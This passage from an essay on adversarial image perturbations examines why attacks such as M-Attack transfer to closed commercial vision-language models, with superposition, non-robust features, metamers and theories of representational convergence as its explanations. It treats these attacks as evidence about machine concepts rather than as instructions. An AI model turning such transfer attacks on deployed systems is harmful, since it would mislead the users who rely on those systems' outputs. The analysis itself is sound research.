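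Superposition leads to transfer only if two networks pack their features in similar ways. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which introduced the idea, says that superposition "could arguably predict" transfer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this prediction with small networks that compress seven classes into two dimensions. When the classes occurred independently in the training data, separately trained networks arranged them differently and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When some classes occurred in pairs, 33 per cent did. When all the classes followed one overall pattern of co-occurrence, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

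On this account, perturbations should transfer to commercial models if those models' training pictures contain similar combinations of things, such as elephants with rivers and dust. The common-origin explanation makes an overlapping prediction, but this account doesn't require the models to have been trained on the same pictures.

Stevinson and colleagues found the same structure in vision transformers. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the classes. The average correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when they compressed the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

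Gorton and Lewis's proposal weakens the inference that a perturbation people can't interpret must work through features they can't interpret. They expect perturbations to look like noise because each one activates many unrelated features, any of which might make sense to a person on its own. They likewise explain Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling result as learning from combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. A closed model could then have an elephant feature much like ours and still report an elephant in a picture that contains no trace of one. Perturbations that show recognizable details of the target don't fit this expectation well, unless those details are present in addition to the interference.

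### Three meanings of "humanlike"

The evidence so far seems contradictory partly because "humanlike" can refer to three different claims. The first is that a feature represents a concept such as "elephant", so it responds to elephants in ordinary pictures and leads the model to mention them. The second is that a person can recognize an elephant in the patterns that activate the feature. The third is that the same evidence counts for as much in the model's decision as in a person's.

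The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues predict the right class, so they meet the standard for what a feature stands for, but they apparently don't meet the standard for appearance. In the altered ostrich picture, the model's answer mentions an elephant, so whatever the perturbation activates stands for elephants, at least in the model's output. If viewers could name the elephant from the perturbation, and removing its recognizable parts ended the effect, the feature would also meet the standard for appearance. Even then, a person who sees the altered picture still says "ostrich", so people and the model would share the feature's content but give different weight to faint evidence.

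People have good reason to give little weight to a very faint elephant laid over a sharp ostrich. A real elephant would hide whatever stood behind it, so the faint one is more likely to be a reflection or a fault in the picture. People do not ignore such evidence entirely, since Veerabadran and colleagues found that similar perturbations shifted people's choices by a few percentage points. GPT-4o sometimes described one picture as a layer over the other, which suggests that models can also weigh the evidence this way, but they usually report only the elephant.

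One reply is that the difference in weight is a difference in concepts. Having the concept of an elephant partly means knowing what counts as one. A system that calls a clear photograph of an ostrich an elephant draws the boundary of the concept in a different place than people do. Its agreement with people on ordinary photographs shows only that those photographs are far from the disputed part of the boundary. This difference matters to anyone who relies on a model's concepts in unfamiliar conditions.

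The opposite reply is that the model's perception is wrong but its concept is intact. Someone who mistakes a coat on a door for an intruder still has a normal concept of an intruder, so misapplying a concept doesn't by itself show that the concept is unlike a human one. Similarly, a language model that receives numbers representing an elephant is right, given those numbers, to describe an elephant.

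The comparison with the coat is imperfect because people mostly make such mistakes in poor light and correct them when they look again, whereas the models err on pictures that are clear to us. Additional reasoning doesn't reliably help the models, but this is weak evidence against the comparison, because the reasoning may not involve a second look at the picture.

Retraining offers a better test. If only the weights are wrong, training should be able to correct them without harming the network's other abilities. Adversarial training did not do this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. The robust classifier scored 86.5 per cent on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, against 94.1 per cent for the ordinary one, and 82.9 against 94.8 per cent on the ImageNet classes. The ordinary networks had evidently used the fragile evidence to classify ordinary pictures correctly, so their mistake was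 not just a wrong setting that training could correct without reducing accuracy. Another training method had better results.

### Where attacks fall

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared how much people and networks rely on different parts of a picture. They used maps from ClickMe, a project in which people marked the parts of photographs that matter for recognition, such as animals' faces and cars' wheels. For each of 283 networks and 1,000 photographs, they found the smallest perturbation they could that changed the network's answer, then correlated its location with the human map.

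More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (a correlation of 0.70 across networks), but these perturbations coincided less with the parts of the image that people use (a correlation of −0.53). Average agreement with human maps of those parts was 0.38 for a network with 79 per cent accuracy and −0.15 for the most accurate network, at almost 90 per cent. The negative value means that the perturbations fell slightly more on parts that people consider unimportant.

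Part of the trend may come from network design, because attacks on vision transformers agreed less with the human maps than attacks on convolutional networks did. A perturbation's location is also weak evidence of its content, as with Menn and colleagues' contours. These attacks were untargeted, whereas M-Attack uses a target image, so a comparable test would check whether its perturbation reproduces the parts of that image that people consider important. Still, the result counts against the idea that getting better at recognition automatically makes networks weigh evidence as people do.

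Linsley and colleagues then trained 14 networks with the neural harmonizer, a method that penalizes a network for relying on different parts of a picture than people do. Attacks on these networks matched the human maps more closely than attacks on any other network. For example, an attack on a picture of a monkey distorted the monkey's face and left the rest of the picture unchanged. The harmonized ResNet-50 was 14 per cent more accurate than an adversarially trained one, though somewhat smaller perturbations could fool it. This supports the view that weights can change without the loss of a concept, at least when the network is trained with data on which parts of a picture people rely on.

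### Images that only a network treats as equal

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Feather and colleagues (2023) asked people to sort model metamers into 16 classes. Model metamers are artificial images that produce the same internal values at a chosen layer as a natural image does. People could recognize some metamers made from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to chance. Adversarial training did the most to make metamers recognizable, but no method closed the gap between people and models.

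M-Attack also moves an image's internal values towards those of a target, so Feather and colleagues' result makes it plausible that an encoder can represent an elephant scene in an image where people see no such scene.

Later work suggests that the search method explains part of the gap. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognizable, but finds that metamers made on several networks together can look natural and recognizable. The search switches between networks every few steps, which removes each one's quirks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search and reports that late-layer images from ordinary networks are much easier to interpret than metamers, as judged by other networks rather than people.

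If a network classifies even one patch of static as an elephant, its elephant category includes something that ours does not, even if other images it classifies as elephants are recognizable. But the ensemble result suggests that the features several networks share are closer to human vision than the features unique to each network. This gives some support to the humanlike account, because a perturbation that fools many closed models has to use the shared features.

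### What follows for theories of convergence

Two hypotheses would explain why separately trained models share features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that as models grow, they measure the distance between items of data in increasingly similar ways, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, also covers human minds. It predicts that they and many other learning systems will arrive at much the same high-level concepts, because only a small summary of what happens in one place matters to things far away.

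Researchers still dispute how far models converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged the original evidence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the critique compared similarity scores with those expected by chance. After this correction, overall similarity, as measured by CKA for example, largely stopped growing with model size. Larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours, but not about the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can make the growth disappear, so overall convergence remains an open question.

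Models can also agree without having learned the same thing about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained weights were more similar to each other (CKA 0.864) than trained ones were (0.612), and it attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations and calls for tests of what representations do in a task. Transfer is such a test because the perturbation changes what the models report. It also compares models on perturbed images, whereas researchers usually measure similarity on ordinary ones.

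The models all place the altered ostrich picture near elephants, while people place it near ostriches. Taken at face value, this is evidence for convergence among models and against convergence between models and people, at least for such pictures. How strong the evidence is depends on what causes this pattern.

If recognizable target details cause the error, both hypotheses gain support, because separately built models would be responding to the same parts of an elephant as people do. This would support claims about which concepts the models have, but not about when they apply them. Shared non-robust features would fit the Platonic hypothesis almost as well, because a statistical model of reality may include regularities that people never notice. They would be harder to reconcile with the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its defenders could answer that a pattern which a tiny change can reverse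 isn't the kind of summary they mean, and they could cite Springer and colleagues' finding that slightly robust features are more widely shared. They would then have to accept that networks also converge on much that is not a natural abstraction, and that a model can recognize ordinary elephants without necessarily using our concept of an elephant.

If the perturbations transfer because the models share encoders or training data, they are weak evidence about either hypothesis, since both concern convergence between systems that learned independently. Superposition would also make the errors poor evidence about concepts, because models might share both human concepts and the way those concepts interfere with each other. Even a perturbation that people can't interpret would then be compatible with both hypotheses.
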